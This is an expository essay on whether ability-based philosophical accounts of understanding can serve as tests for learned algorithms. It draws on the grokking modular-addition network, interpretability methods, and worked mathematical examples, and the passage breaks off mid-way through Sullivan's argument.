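# Ability-based accounts of understanding as tests for learned algorithms

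## Learned algorithms and the question of understanding

Ability accounts of understanding hold that understanding something means being able to do certain things with what one knows, such as explaining it and applying it to new cases. Philosophers developed these accounts with people in mind, so learned algorithms are an unusual test case. A learned algorithm is a procedure that forms inside a neural network as it trains on examples. No programmer writes it, but researchers can analyze how it works afterwards.

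The best-studied example is a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their modulus was 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network received 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums with their answers, but no rule or definition of addition. Each number was represented by a symbol with no visible relation to the others. By the end of training, the network correctly answered nearly all the sums it had never seen, too.

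Whether the network has grasped a principle or only produces answers, as a pocket calculator does, depends on what happens inside it and on what exactly the word "understands" is meant to describe.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input is converted to numbers, which go through rounds of multiplying and adding to produce a score for each possible answer. The network's answer is the option with the highest score. The same input can produce very different scores depending on the weights.

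To train a network, a program feeds it some examples, measures how far its scores fall from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, often many thousands of times. Nobody chooses the final weights, and they stay fixed once training stops. Many training runs also use weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero and so favours solutions with small weights.

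Nanda and colleagues used a transformer, the design that also underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. The input then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to these lists. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the work of one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

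$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Here $h$ stands for the lists as they enter the layer, and $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the combined contribution of the layer's attention heads. An attention head carries information from one token to another. In "the muddy bank", for example, a head can carry information from "muddy" to "bank", marking it as the side of a river rather than a place to keep money. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Its units are neurons, and a typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total only if it exceeds a threshold. MLPs combine the information the heads have brought together and add associated facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco.

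Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare this process to a jury room where a new panel of jurors arrives every morning. The jurors never meet the previous panel and have only the notes on the table, to which they add their own. On the last day, the panel must return one verdict. Each panel represents a layer, and the notes represent the numbers in the running lists. These numbers, called activations, vary with the input, whereas the weights are the same for all inputs.

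### Memorising, generalising and grokking

Researchers test a network on held-out cases, which are inputs of the same kind as the training examples but not used in training. Teachers do the same when they set exam sums that were not in the homework. A pupil who memorised the homework answers and one who learned to add will both do well on the homework, but only the one who learned to add will do well in the exam.

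A system that memorises answers can even score higher on familiar cases than one that calculates them. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements, while EQUATION uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, which leaves out air friction. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent. But only EQUATION can make a prediction for a time missing from the table.

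Held-out tests are also limited, because their cases resemble those used in training. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from out-of-distribution tests, which use kinds of cases that training did not cover. For the network that adds modulo 113, a held-out sum is a new pairing of two familiar symbols. The network has no symbol for 200 and no input for specifying a different modulus.

Researchers had expected networks to memorise tables like this one, and at first the networks do. Grokking is a late, often sudden rise in accuracy on unseen cases after a network has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the discovery happened by accident when a researcher went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. The name comes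 from the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for an alien form of deep understanding.

In the best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got the training half almost perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get that half right as well. Such long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose more nearly together. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it only memorised, even with 95 per cent of the entries to learn from.

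Power and colleagues also point out that when the symbols are bare, addition modulo 96 is indistinguishable from multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero), because the two have the same table once the symbols are renamed. A network that fills in the blanks has found a structure common to both, and its training doesn't determine which of the two operations it has learned. Anyone who credits it with understanding addition has to explain why the operation it understands is addition rather than multiplication.

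Grokking is less sudden than it appears. Nanda and colleagues tracked the internals of their network during training and found three phases. The network first memorised its examples. A general procedure then developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Finally, accuracy rose sharply as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

The delay itself is also weak evidence about whether a network understands, despite the name "grokking". Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or plane to data, which few people would credit with insight. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, could induce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and remove it from the arithmetic tasks where Power and colleagues had seen it. Any understanding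 would have to lie in the procedure that the network ends up with, rather than in how late in training the procedure appeared.

### In-context learning and circuits

Grokking happens through changes to the weights. Large language models can also pick up a pattern or rule from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a model will continue with "Nairobi", although the prompt doesn't say that the task is to name capitals.

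Beckmann and Queloz describe a very simple mechanism of this kind, the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan once and later reaches the word "Michael" again. An attention head in an early layer has already marked the token "Jordan" as coming after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer finds the token with that mark and raises the score for "Jordan" as the next word. The same two heads do this for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the mechanism does not require any stored information about basketball players.

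An induction head is an example of a circuit, a small part of a neural network that carries out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define a circuit more exactly as a portion of a diagram of the network's whole calculation, in which the points are components, such as heads and MLPs, and the arrows show which component feeds which. In one common approach, researchers choose a set of inputs that require some capability and look for the smallest portion of the diagram that can reproduce the model's performance on them. A circuit in this sense is always specific to a particular task, and the evidence for it covers only the inputs in the set.

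### How researchers find out what a circuit does

Probing tests whether a network's activations carry information about some property. Researchers record the activations on many inputs, label each input for the property, and fit a simple formula (the probe) that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the list of activations and $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and it predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it.

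Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy that shows what is missing. Two friends often play the board game Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can hear them but not see the board, starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. The players find seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the current position. This correlation is striking but could still be a coincidence, so they rearrange a few seeds. The crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the rearranged position, which makes it hard to deny that the crow relies on the seeds.

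Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from written lists of moves alone. Probes could read the state of every square from its activations with almost perfect accuracy. Researchers then altered the activations that represented a disc, and the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. This causal test gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the list of moves stayed the same, so the change in output must have come from the altered activations.

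In ablation, the crudest causal test, researchers switch off part of a network to see what it was needed for. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied represents numbers as positions on circles, and its procedure relies on waves at five frequencies. Removing those five reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. But Queloz and Beckmann report that when researchers suppress an attention head that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses for copying a name, backup heads in later layers copy the name instead. So even if removing a part does no harm, the network may have been using it.

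Patching is a more delicate method, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes as predicted. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such methods for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". In a third run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt, but researchers replace the activation at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Researchers repeat the test over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

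No single intervention is conclusive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, considers the evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Even then, the conclusion can be wrong, because a patch can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, several circuits may do the same job, or the explanation may fit only a narrow set of inputs.

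### Three candidates for what understands

Chen and colleagues recommend phrasing every question about understanding as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it may understand. For learned algorithms, S can be any of three things, which can differ in their abilities.

The smallest candidate is the circuit. In the modular-addition network, after the clean-up, the circuit is nearly the whole network. In a large language model, it is one part among very many. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on a circuit that correctly evaluates syllogisms by their logical form. Other parts of the same model respond to whether the premises sound plausible, and they can override the circuit, so the model can get an argument wrong even when the circuit gets it right. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with odd premises about apples and institutions than one with plausible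 premises.

When most people ask whether a named system understands English or arithmetic, they mean the trained model with its weights fixed. Queloz and Beckmann also attribute understanding to the model, but they hold that it understands in virtue of its circuits.

The remaining candidate is the model reasoning in writing. To produce one token, a model sends its input through the stack of layers once, and a single pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, later passes can read them and build on them, much as a person who cannot multiply two four-digit numbers mentally can do it with pencil and paper. The model then solves more problems with the same weights. A model that fails to answer at once may therefore still succeed in writing, but that success does not show that any one circuit could have solved the problem. The modular-addition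 network offers no such third candidate, because it outputs only a single number.

Three abilities from philosophers' longer lists can serve as tests of whether any of these candidates understands. Explaining means giving the reason an answer is right. Answering a what-if question means working out how an outcome would differ under another condition or rule, for instance that 60 + 70 would give 30 if the modulus were 100. Applying the principle to new cases means using the same rule correctly on a case that played no part in learning it, such as a held-out sum or a question about which weekday comes ten days after a Friday.

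## Understanding as a set of abilities

Discussions of which abilities make up understanding often start from a list in the philosopher Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016). Hills writes about "understanding why", which is understanding the reason for a fact, as opposed to knowing only that it is a fact. She calls the fact p and the reason q. In modular addition, p could be the fact that 60 + 70 is 17, and q the fact that the ordinary sum is 130 and the numbers wrap around at 113.

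### Hills's six abilities

On Hills's account, someone who understands why p has six abilities, which Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, reproduce in their own defence of the ability view. In slightly simplified wording, the person can:

1. follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives;
2. explain why p in their own words;
3. conclude that p, or that p is probable, from the information that q;
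4. conclude that p′, or that p′ is probable, from the information that q′, where p′ and q′ are similar to p and q but not identical to them;
5. give the right explanation, q, on being told that p;
6. give the right explanation, q′, on being told that p′.

Abilities 1 and 2 concern explanations in words. Ability 3 is inferring the fact from the reason, such as the answer 17 from the wrap at 113, and ability 5 is inferring the reason from the fact. Abilities 4 and 6 are the same two inferences in a similar case, such as 80 + 90, where the answer is 57.

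Hills calls the whole set of abilities cognitive control. Philosophers often say that a person who understands something has "grasped" it, and Hills tries to spell out the metaphor. To grasp the relation between a fact and its reason is to have it under one's control, so that one can manipulate it at will, much as one can turn over an object in one's hand. Someone who can recite "because the numbers wrap round at 113" but can do nothing else with it lacks this control. Hills leaves open whether understanding consists in these abilities or only gives rise to them, though she favours the view that they are at least part of it.

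She also requires that a person who understands why p believes that p and that q is the reason. The six abilities don't guarantee these beliefs. A student who rejects the theory of evolution can still learn to explain, in the textbook's terms, why bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and can apply the same explanation to insects that become resistant to pesticides. The student may have all six abilities without believing the explanation.

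The belief condition is hard to apply to a machine. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove complain that philosophers use "belief" for quite different things. If a belief is an inner state with a certain content, we can't establish from a system's answers whether it has one. The condition comes closer to being testable if believing something means being disposed to act and speak accordingly. The student gives one account of the bacteria in the exam and another at home, and a language model could likewise explain a sum correctly in reply to one prompt and contradict that explanation in reply to the next. On this second reading, the belief condition requires consistency across settings in addition to Hills's six abilities.

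### Knowing why on someone else's word

Hills distinguishes understanding why from knowing why mainly because testimony can give someone knowledge without understanding. Suppose a fire investigator tells a couple that faulty wiring burned down their house, and they tell their young daughter. If the investigator is reliable and the daughter believes her parents, she knows why the house burned down. Most philosophers who discuss such cases agree that she doesn't yet understand why. She can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire, recognize the danger of a frayed lamp cord, or say what the family could have done to prevent the fire.

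A speaker can pass on the information that q is the reason for p just by saying so, but the listener has to acquire the ability to use that information, usually through practice or further teaching. Listeners differ in how much of this ability they lack. An electrician who hears the same sentence about the wiring understands at once, because she already has nearly all the abilities and lacked only the fact.

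The same happens with sums. A teacher tells a pupil that 60 + 70 comes to 17 because the numbers wrap round at 113. The pupil now knows why. If the pupil then has no idea what 60 + 80 comes to, Hills would say that the pupil does not understand why. (The answer is 27.)

Unlike the daughter, who has the reason but lacks the abilities, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained gives the right answers in new cases without ever having been given the reason. Even if testimony cases show that having the right sentence is not enough for understanding, they leave open whether someone could understand without having it.

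Hills counts these abilities as a kind of know-how. Sullivan rejects this classification in *Understanding*, arguing that ordinary knowledge of facts already involves abilities of the same kind.

### Abilities as the mark of understanding

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove go further than Hills, who leaves open whether the abilities constitute understanding. They argue that the abilities are the mark of understanding, the feature that makes it correct to say that someone understands, whereas a symptom would only be evidence of understanding. On their account, to say that a subject understands X is to say that it has "sufficient abilities appropriate to X in context C". The subject need not be human, and they mention artificial systems as one reason for wanting a clear criterion.

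Their argument proceeds by eliminating candidates for the mark of understanding. One they eliminate is the feeling of understanding, the "aha" when something falls into place. People can understand without this feeling, and they can have it and be wrong. Hindsight bias makes them overestimate what they knew earlier, and overconfidence makes them sure of false answers. Hardly anyone now defends the feeling as the mark of understanding, although it may still motivate people to look for explanations.

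The more serious rival view is that understanding is a mental state, such as an accurate inner picture of how something works. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove have two objections to it. First, nobody can look into another person's mind, so if a private state were the criterion for understanding, nobody could tell whether Euclid understood geometry. Second, nothing about a mental state by itself makes it the right one. To decide which state is correct for understanding why the square root of 2 is irrational, people ask what the state lets its owner do. If someone turned out to be extremely competent at geometry while having quite unfamiliar mental states, we would count those states as suitable too rather than deny that the person understands.

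The objection about access is much weaker for neural networks, because researchers can record and alter their activations. The other objection still applies. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove argue that even if each mental state corresponded to a particular brain state that a scanner could detect, someone would still have to work out which states are valuable. Similarly, a researcher who finds numbers laid out on circles inside a network still has to work out whether the circles are valuable, and they count in favour of understanding because of what the network can do with them.

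An obvious objection to any ability account is that a person can do the right thing by luck or by rote, without understanding. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove answer that such a performance is too narrow. An ability covers a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise, and understanding requires many abilities. A pupil who has memorised the answers fails when someone rewords a question, changes a number in it, or asks for the mistake in another pupil's work. Similarly, they describe someone who follows a rule blindly as lost as soon as a problem goes beyond the rule. They locate what is missing in further performances and see no need to look for it in the mind.

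This reply commits them to the view that a system with a wide enough range of appropriate abilities understands, whatever goes on inside it. They accept this, and argue that as the range grows, it becomes harder to justify denying that the system understands. They also do not treat a calculator's ability to calculate as different in kind from a person's. In their view, a mathematician differs from a calculator because the mathematician can do far more, and does it when it is appropriate.

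Ability-based accounts allow for abilities that are temporarily blocked. A person with tape over her mouth still understands, even though she can't explain anything, because she would explain if someone took the tape off. A language model's circuit for judging syllogisms may be a similar case, since other parts of the model can override it when the premises sound odd. Whether it is depends on what the model does once researchers remove the interference.

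Ability-based accounts also allow that someone can understand something without being able to put it into words. The mathematician Reuben Hersh observed that students learn what it is to prove something by imitating their professors, and later become professors who can't say what it is either. It would be strange to conclude that mathematicians don't understand proof. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove hold that people who can't articulate what they understand lack one valuable ability and so understand to a lower degree, but that their other abilities still count. The same reasoning would apply to a network that can't produce words.

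### Seeing consequences without calculating

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, partly in joint work with Dennis Dieks, proposed a different ability as the test for understanding a scientific theory. On their account, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". De Regt says that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

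For example, the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules explains why heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. The molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A physicist can see this without writing down an equation. Another person might use the gas law to calculate the exact pressure without knowing why it rose.

Modular addition also has consequences of this sort. The numbers 60 and 70 are both even, but modulo 113 they add up to 17, which is odd. Someone who understands the rule can see that this happens because wrapping round subtracts 113, an odd number, which turns an even total into an odd one. With a modulus of 100, two even numbers could never give an odd answer. Seeing this doesn't require working out any particular sum, and a person could get every sum in the table right without noticing it.

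De Regt offers this as a sufficient condition for a theory to be intelligible, at least in sciences with mathematical theories, so scientists who fail the test may still understand the theory in some other way. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object to the phrase about exact calculation because they see nothing wrong with exactness itself. De Regt presumably added the phrase because people can calculate without knowing what they are doing. The objection seems right for arithmetic, where the interesting consequences are often exact numbers. The remaining demand is that someone who understands a rule should be able to see some of its general consequences as well as its result in each single case.

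### Two proofs of one theorem

Mathematicians regularly publish new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, which would be pointless if they wanted only to know which statements are true. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses the example of a theorem that goes back to the ancient mathematician Diophantus. If x and y are each the sum of two squares of whole numbers, so is xy. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

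One proof needs only school algebra. Write x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then

$$xy = a^2c^2 + b^2d^2 + a^2d^2 + b^2c^2 = (ac - bd)^2 + (ad + bc)^2.$$

The proof gets from the middle expression to the last one by subtracting 2abcd and adding it back. Anyone can check that the two sides agree, but nothing in the proof explains why a person would think of this step, and in Avigad's view the proof leaves the result mysterious.

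The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. There are two such roots, i and −i, and the rules of arithmetic treat them exactly alike. Swapping one for the other throughout a calculation therefore leaves the calculation correct. The conjugate of α = a + bi is the number that results from the swap, $\bar{\alpha} = a - bi$, and it follows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. Now define the norm of α as

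$$N(\alpha) = \alpha\bar{\alpha} = (a + bi)(a - bi) = a^2 + b^2.$$

Norms of Gaussian integers are thus exactly the sums of two squares. And the norm of a product is the product of the norms, because

$$N(\alpha\beta) = \alpha\beta \cdot \bar{\alpha}\bar{\beta} = \alpha\bar{\alpha} \cdot \beta\bar{\beta} = N(\alpha)N(\beta).$$

So if x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

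Avigad reports that people typically have an "aha" moment when they first see this proof, and that it pleases even experts. He takes this feeling as a sign that there is something for a theory to explain, and looks for the explanation in abilities.

The Gaussian proof makes several abilities easier to acquire. A reader who has forgotten the algebraic formula can recover it by multiplying a + bi by c + di. The reader can also see why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7², while replacing 3 + 2i with its conjugate gives 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1². The reader can also adapt the proof to show that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² has the same form, by using a square root of −2 in place of i. For instance, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

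A reader who has only the algebraic proof knows the theorem just as securely and can follow every step, but has little reason to expect the related theorem to be true and little idea how to look for its proof. In Hills's terms, the two readers are about equal on abilities 1 and 3, and differ most on abilities 4 and 6, which concern similar cases. The theorem does not carry over to sums of three squares, however, and a reader who expects it to has taken the resemblance too far. The numbers 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (1² + 1² + 1² and 2² + 1² + 0²), but their product, 15, is not.

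### Avigad on reasoning and concepts

Avigad's general view is that mathematical understanding consists of the abilities that let someone reason successfully. He treats knowledge as a stock of definitions, theorems and proofs that is static until someone uses it. Reasoning takes many steps, each with far more possible moves than anyone could try, and understanding guides a person to the useful ones.

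Avigad treats concepts in the same way. A group is a collection with an operation that obeys a few basic rules. The numbers from 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113 are an example. People naturally explain what it means for a student to understand the concept of a group by listing things the student can do, such as state the definition, recognise groups and come up with new ones, tell different types apart, and apply theorems about them. Avigad concludes that when people talk about understanding a concept, they have a "bundle of abilities" in mind. The abilities in the bundle vary. Someone who says that a first-year student understands groups has fewer abilities in mind than someone who says it of an expert.

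Avigad made a similar list for proofs in an earlier essay, *Understanding Proofs* (2008). Someone who understands a proof can fill in details when a sceptic asks and give an overview of the whole. They can say which steps are novel and which are routine, and show where the argument needs each assumption by finding an example where it fails without that assumption. They can also suggest generalisations, restate the proof in other terms or relate it to a diagram. Avigad ends the list with "and so on" and means it to stay open.

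He argues that a theory of understanding can describe these abilities without explaining how they are implemented. A student, a computer program, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians might have the same ability. Explaining how each of them does it is a job for cognitive science, computer science or history. On this view, it is reasonable to ask whether a network understands addition, whatever the network is made of.

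Avigad explicitly denies that he cares only about outward behaviour. He places his approach closer to those in cognitive science that describe the mental representations behind behaviour, though he adds that one can't separate representations from the processes that act on them. He regards abilities as having parts. The ability to add numbers of several digits, for example, presupposes the ability to add single digits and to keep track of place value. Describing how abilities depend on one another can then help explain a person's performance.

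Avigad would therefore criticise a look-up table of every sum up to 999 + 999 on different grounds from Delarivière and Van Kerkhove. They would object that the table can't answer 1,000 + 1,000 or find the mistake in a wrong sum. Avigad could also object that, although the table gives the right answer to 38 + 47, no part of it adds 8 and 7 and carries the 1. Testing a learned algorithm against Avigad's objection means examining its procedure as well as its answers, though Avigad would leave the details of weights and activations to others.

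### Understanding a proof by finding its plan

In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) offer a more exact account for the special case of proofs. They begin with a distinction mathematicians often make between checking a proof and understanding it. Henri Poincaré wrote that most people who study a proof want to know not only whether each step is correct, but also why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

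Hamami and Morris propose that a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct the plan underlying it. They define a plan as a tree of intentions. The intention to prove the theorem is at the top, and it branches into successively more specific intentions until every branch ends in a step that a person can carry out directly. To reconstruct the plan, the reader must work out the shape of the tree, which shows what each step is for, and reproduce by her own reasoning the decisions that led from each intention to the ones below it.

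Their example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, and

$$n^2 + 3n = (2k)^2 + 3(2k) = 2(2k^2 + 3k),$$

which is even. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, and the expression works out as 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is even too.

A reader can verify this proof by checking the algebra line by line. To understand it, the reader has to see that the author split the task into one case for even numbers and one for odd numbers, and planned from the start to join the two results in the last step. The reader must also see why someone would choose this split, which is easy here because treating even and odd numbers separately is a standard way to prove something about all whole numbers. In each case, the aim is then to rewrite the expression as 2 times a whole number, which explains the algebra.

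Another proof that n² + 3n is even follows a different plan. The expression factors as n(n + 3), and one of n and n + 3 is always even, so the product is even. A reader can fully understand the proof by cases without ever thinking of this one. Understanding a proof and understanding why the theorem is true are therefore separate achievements, though Hamami and Morris note that the first often leads to the second.

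They regard their account as compatible with Avigad's, which describes the state of someone who understands a proof, while theirs describes how a person reaches that state. Reconstructing a plan itself takes abilities, above all the ability to reason about what to do next.

Their account also covers proofs that no one planned, such as one that a mathematician found partly by luck or one that an artificial system produced. A reader can still treat such a proof as if it followed a rational plan, and construct a plan that fits. The reader is then the one who understands the proof. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues came to understand their network's procedure when they worked out the purpose of each step. It doesn't follow that the network understood it, since training produced the procedure without any plan that the network could have followed or reconstructed.

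### Where the accounts differ

These philosophers all connect understanding with abilities, but they would test a learned algorithm differently. They choose different abilities partly because they are concerned with understanding different things. Hills is interested in single facts and their reasons, de Regt in scientific theories, and Hamami and Morris in proofs. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove conclude from this that no single list of abilities could be complete, and that people in each field have to decide which abilities matter for their own purposes. This makes their account hard to refute, but whoever applies it still has to work out which abilities to test. Hills's list is the easiest to apply to a system that does sums, because each answer is a fact with a definite reason.

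They also differ on how many abilities are enough. Hills says that a person who understands has all six of her abilities, so a system without one of them lacks at least the kind of understanding that people can put into words (she also recognises an implicit kind). For de Regt, a single ability is enough to make a theory intelligible. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove require "sufficient" abilities, and what counts as sufficient depends on the context. A network that can only output numbers fails if explaining in one's own words is compulsory, but it may understand to some degree if that is just one ability among many.

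Most of them accept that understanding comes in degrees, but only Hamami and Morris say how to measure it. They propose measuring the proportion of a proof's plan that a person has reconstructed, giving the difficult parts more weight if necessary. This works because the plan has a definite number of parts, whereas abilities do not come in natural units. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove point out that the ability to multiply 5 by 6 is much narrower than the ability to multiply any two single digits, and that nothing determines which of them to count as one ability. Having four of Hills's six abilities therefore does not mean that a system understands two-thirds of the matter.

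The greatest difficulty for testing is deciding how similar a "similar case" has to be. Hills says only that p′ and q′ are similar to p and q without being identical. If a network has seen 60 + 70 in training, 70 + 60 is a new input, but the network could get it right by remembering the old answer and ignoring the order. If researchers pick 30 per cent of all the sums at random for training, about 30 per cent of the held-out sums will be the reverse of sums the network has seen. A sum such as 80 + 90, where neither order occurred in training, is a better test. Changing the modulus is a bigger step from the training sums, and asking which weekday comes ten days after a Friday is bigger still, because the question has no explicit modulus.

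How far the new cases should be from the old ones depends on the purpose of the test. If they are too close, a system can succeed from memory. If they are too far away, failure proves little, since a child who can add perfectly well may not see that hours on a clock follow a related rule. With the theorem about three squares, there are also cases that look similar but where the principle does not hold, and someone who understands it should notice this. It is sensible to test at several distances and report each result separately, because the claim that a system can "apply the principle to new cases" means little unless we know which cases.

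### Six questions for a system that adds

The table below turns each of Hills's abilities into a question for a system that adds numbers modulo 113. For abilities that involve a similar case, it gives a near version with the same modulus and a far version with a different one. The system could have memorised the answer to any single question, so a tester would have to ask each one many times with different numbers.

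Researchers cannot ask these questions as worded of a network whose only inputs are two number symbols. They can look for counterparts to some of them, for example by altering the internal activity that represents one of the numbers and checking whether the answer changes to match. Ability 2 has no obvious counterpart because it consists of using words.

| Hills's ability | Question for the system | What a correct answer contains |
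|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow someone else's explanation | One explanation of why 60 + 70 comes to 17 takes 113 away from 130. Another takes 117 away from 134. Which is right, and where does the other go wrong? | The explanation with 130 is right; 60 + 70 is not 134, and the wrap is not at 117 |
| 2. Explain in one's own words | Why does 60 + 70 come to 17? | The ordinary sum and the wrap at 113, in wording that the question did not supply |
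| 3. Draw the conclusion from the reason | The ordinary sum is 130 and the numbers wrap round at 113. What is the answer? | 17 |
| 4. Do so in a similar case | Near: the ordinary sum is 170 and the numbers wrap round at 113. Far: the ordinary sum is 170 and they wrap round at 100. What is the answer in each case? | Near: 57. Far: 70 |
| 5. Supply the reason for the fact | The numbers wrap round at some fixed point, and 60 + 70 comes to 17. Where do they wrap, and how can you tell? | At 113, because 130 is 113 more than 17 |
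| 6. Do so in a similar case | Near: the wrap is the same as before, and 80 + 90 comes to 57. Why? Far: the wrap is somewhere else, and 80 + 90 comes to 70. Where is it? | Near: 170 is 113 more than 57. Far: at 100, because 170 is 100 more than 70 |

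## Understanding as knowledge or as inner structure

Some philosophers reject ability accounts because they think understanding is just knowledge of explanations, and that a list of abilities adds nothing to it. Others think understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures, so that what a system can do is only a sign of it. The network that adds modulo 113 could count as understanding on one view but not the other, because it answers correctly using a procedure that researchers can inspect, but nobody has given it an explanation.

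### Knowing an explanation

Khalifa's *EMU Defended* discusses a simple version of the knowledge view (EMU stands for "explanatory model of understanding"). In this version, a person understands why something is so if she knows the fact, the reason, and what connects them. For 60 + 70, the connection is that wrapping subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more. All of this can be stated in sentences that a person might know to be true.

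Khalifa accepts that abilities matter to understanding, but he claims they are "nothing over and above" those involved in knowing a correct explanation. Knowing almost anything takes some ability, such as eyesight or memory, and knowing a correct explanation takes the ability to tell it from incorrect ones, for instance by running an experiment. Philosophers already have detailed theories of explanation, and he thinks anyone who wants a separate theory of understanding should show what it adds.

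Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, responds to the challenge with an example. He tells his four-year-old daughter that a plane stays up because air moves more slowly under the wing than over it, so the pressure below is greater. She knows what the words mean, believes him and can repeat what he said, but when he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she stares at him blankly. His philosophy students hear the same explanation and see that it also applies to hang-gliders, but they can't work out what would happen if the plane's wings doubled in area. Students who have taken enough physics can work that out too. Newman concludes that his daughter knows the explanation without understanding it, whereas the philosophy students already understand it.

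Khalifa replies that the philosophy students know more. They know that a pressure difference also explains how hang-gliders fly, and they know in more detail how pressure produces lift. On this view, the more a person can explain, the more she understands, so the difference in understanding is only one of degree.

An ability theorist can answer by supposing that the daughter gains the missing knowledge. If she also memorises a sentence about hang-gliders, she still won't be able to answer a question about a gliding bird, while the students can deal with cases that nobody has described to them. A more general sentence may not help either. Newman describes logic students who know from the rules that "not both A and B" entails "if A, then not B", but can't see why. Knowing that one statement follows from another is different from being able to make the inference.

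Khalifa can insist that people who really know the connection can use it. But then their abilities explain why they count as understanding, and the dispute is largely about whether to call those abilities "knowledge". Both sides would test a pupil by asking about new cases.

The choice matters more for a machine, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs. They suggest extending the knowledge view to inner representations that aren't beliefs but have similar explanatory content. Under this extension, a network would have to represent the wrap at 113 as the reason for its answer, beyond having a procedure that conforms to the rule.

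### Sullivan's objection

Sullivan agrees that abilities are part of understanding why. But many philosophers infer from this that understanding is a kind of know-how, and therefore more than knowledge of facts, and she objects to that inference. She thinks it relies on switching between different meanings of "ability".

A beginner at a potter's wheel may make a vase by luck. She was able to make that vase, but she lacks the ability to make vases, which requires succeeding reliably even when conditions vary, such as when the clay has air bubbles. Reliable abilities also differ in what they produce. A potter's ability produces vases and can't be acquired just by watching videos, while a detective's ability to tell which witnesses are trustworthy produces true beliefs. The detective's ability helps give him knowledge of the facts of a case, but nobody concludes that this knowledge is know-how.

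Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Understanding why something is so requires certain abilities.
2. These are abilities to form correct judgments, like the detective's, and not abilities to perform practical tasks, like the potter's.
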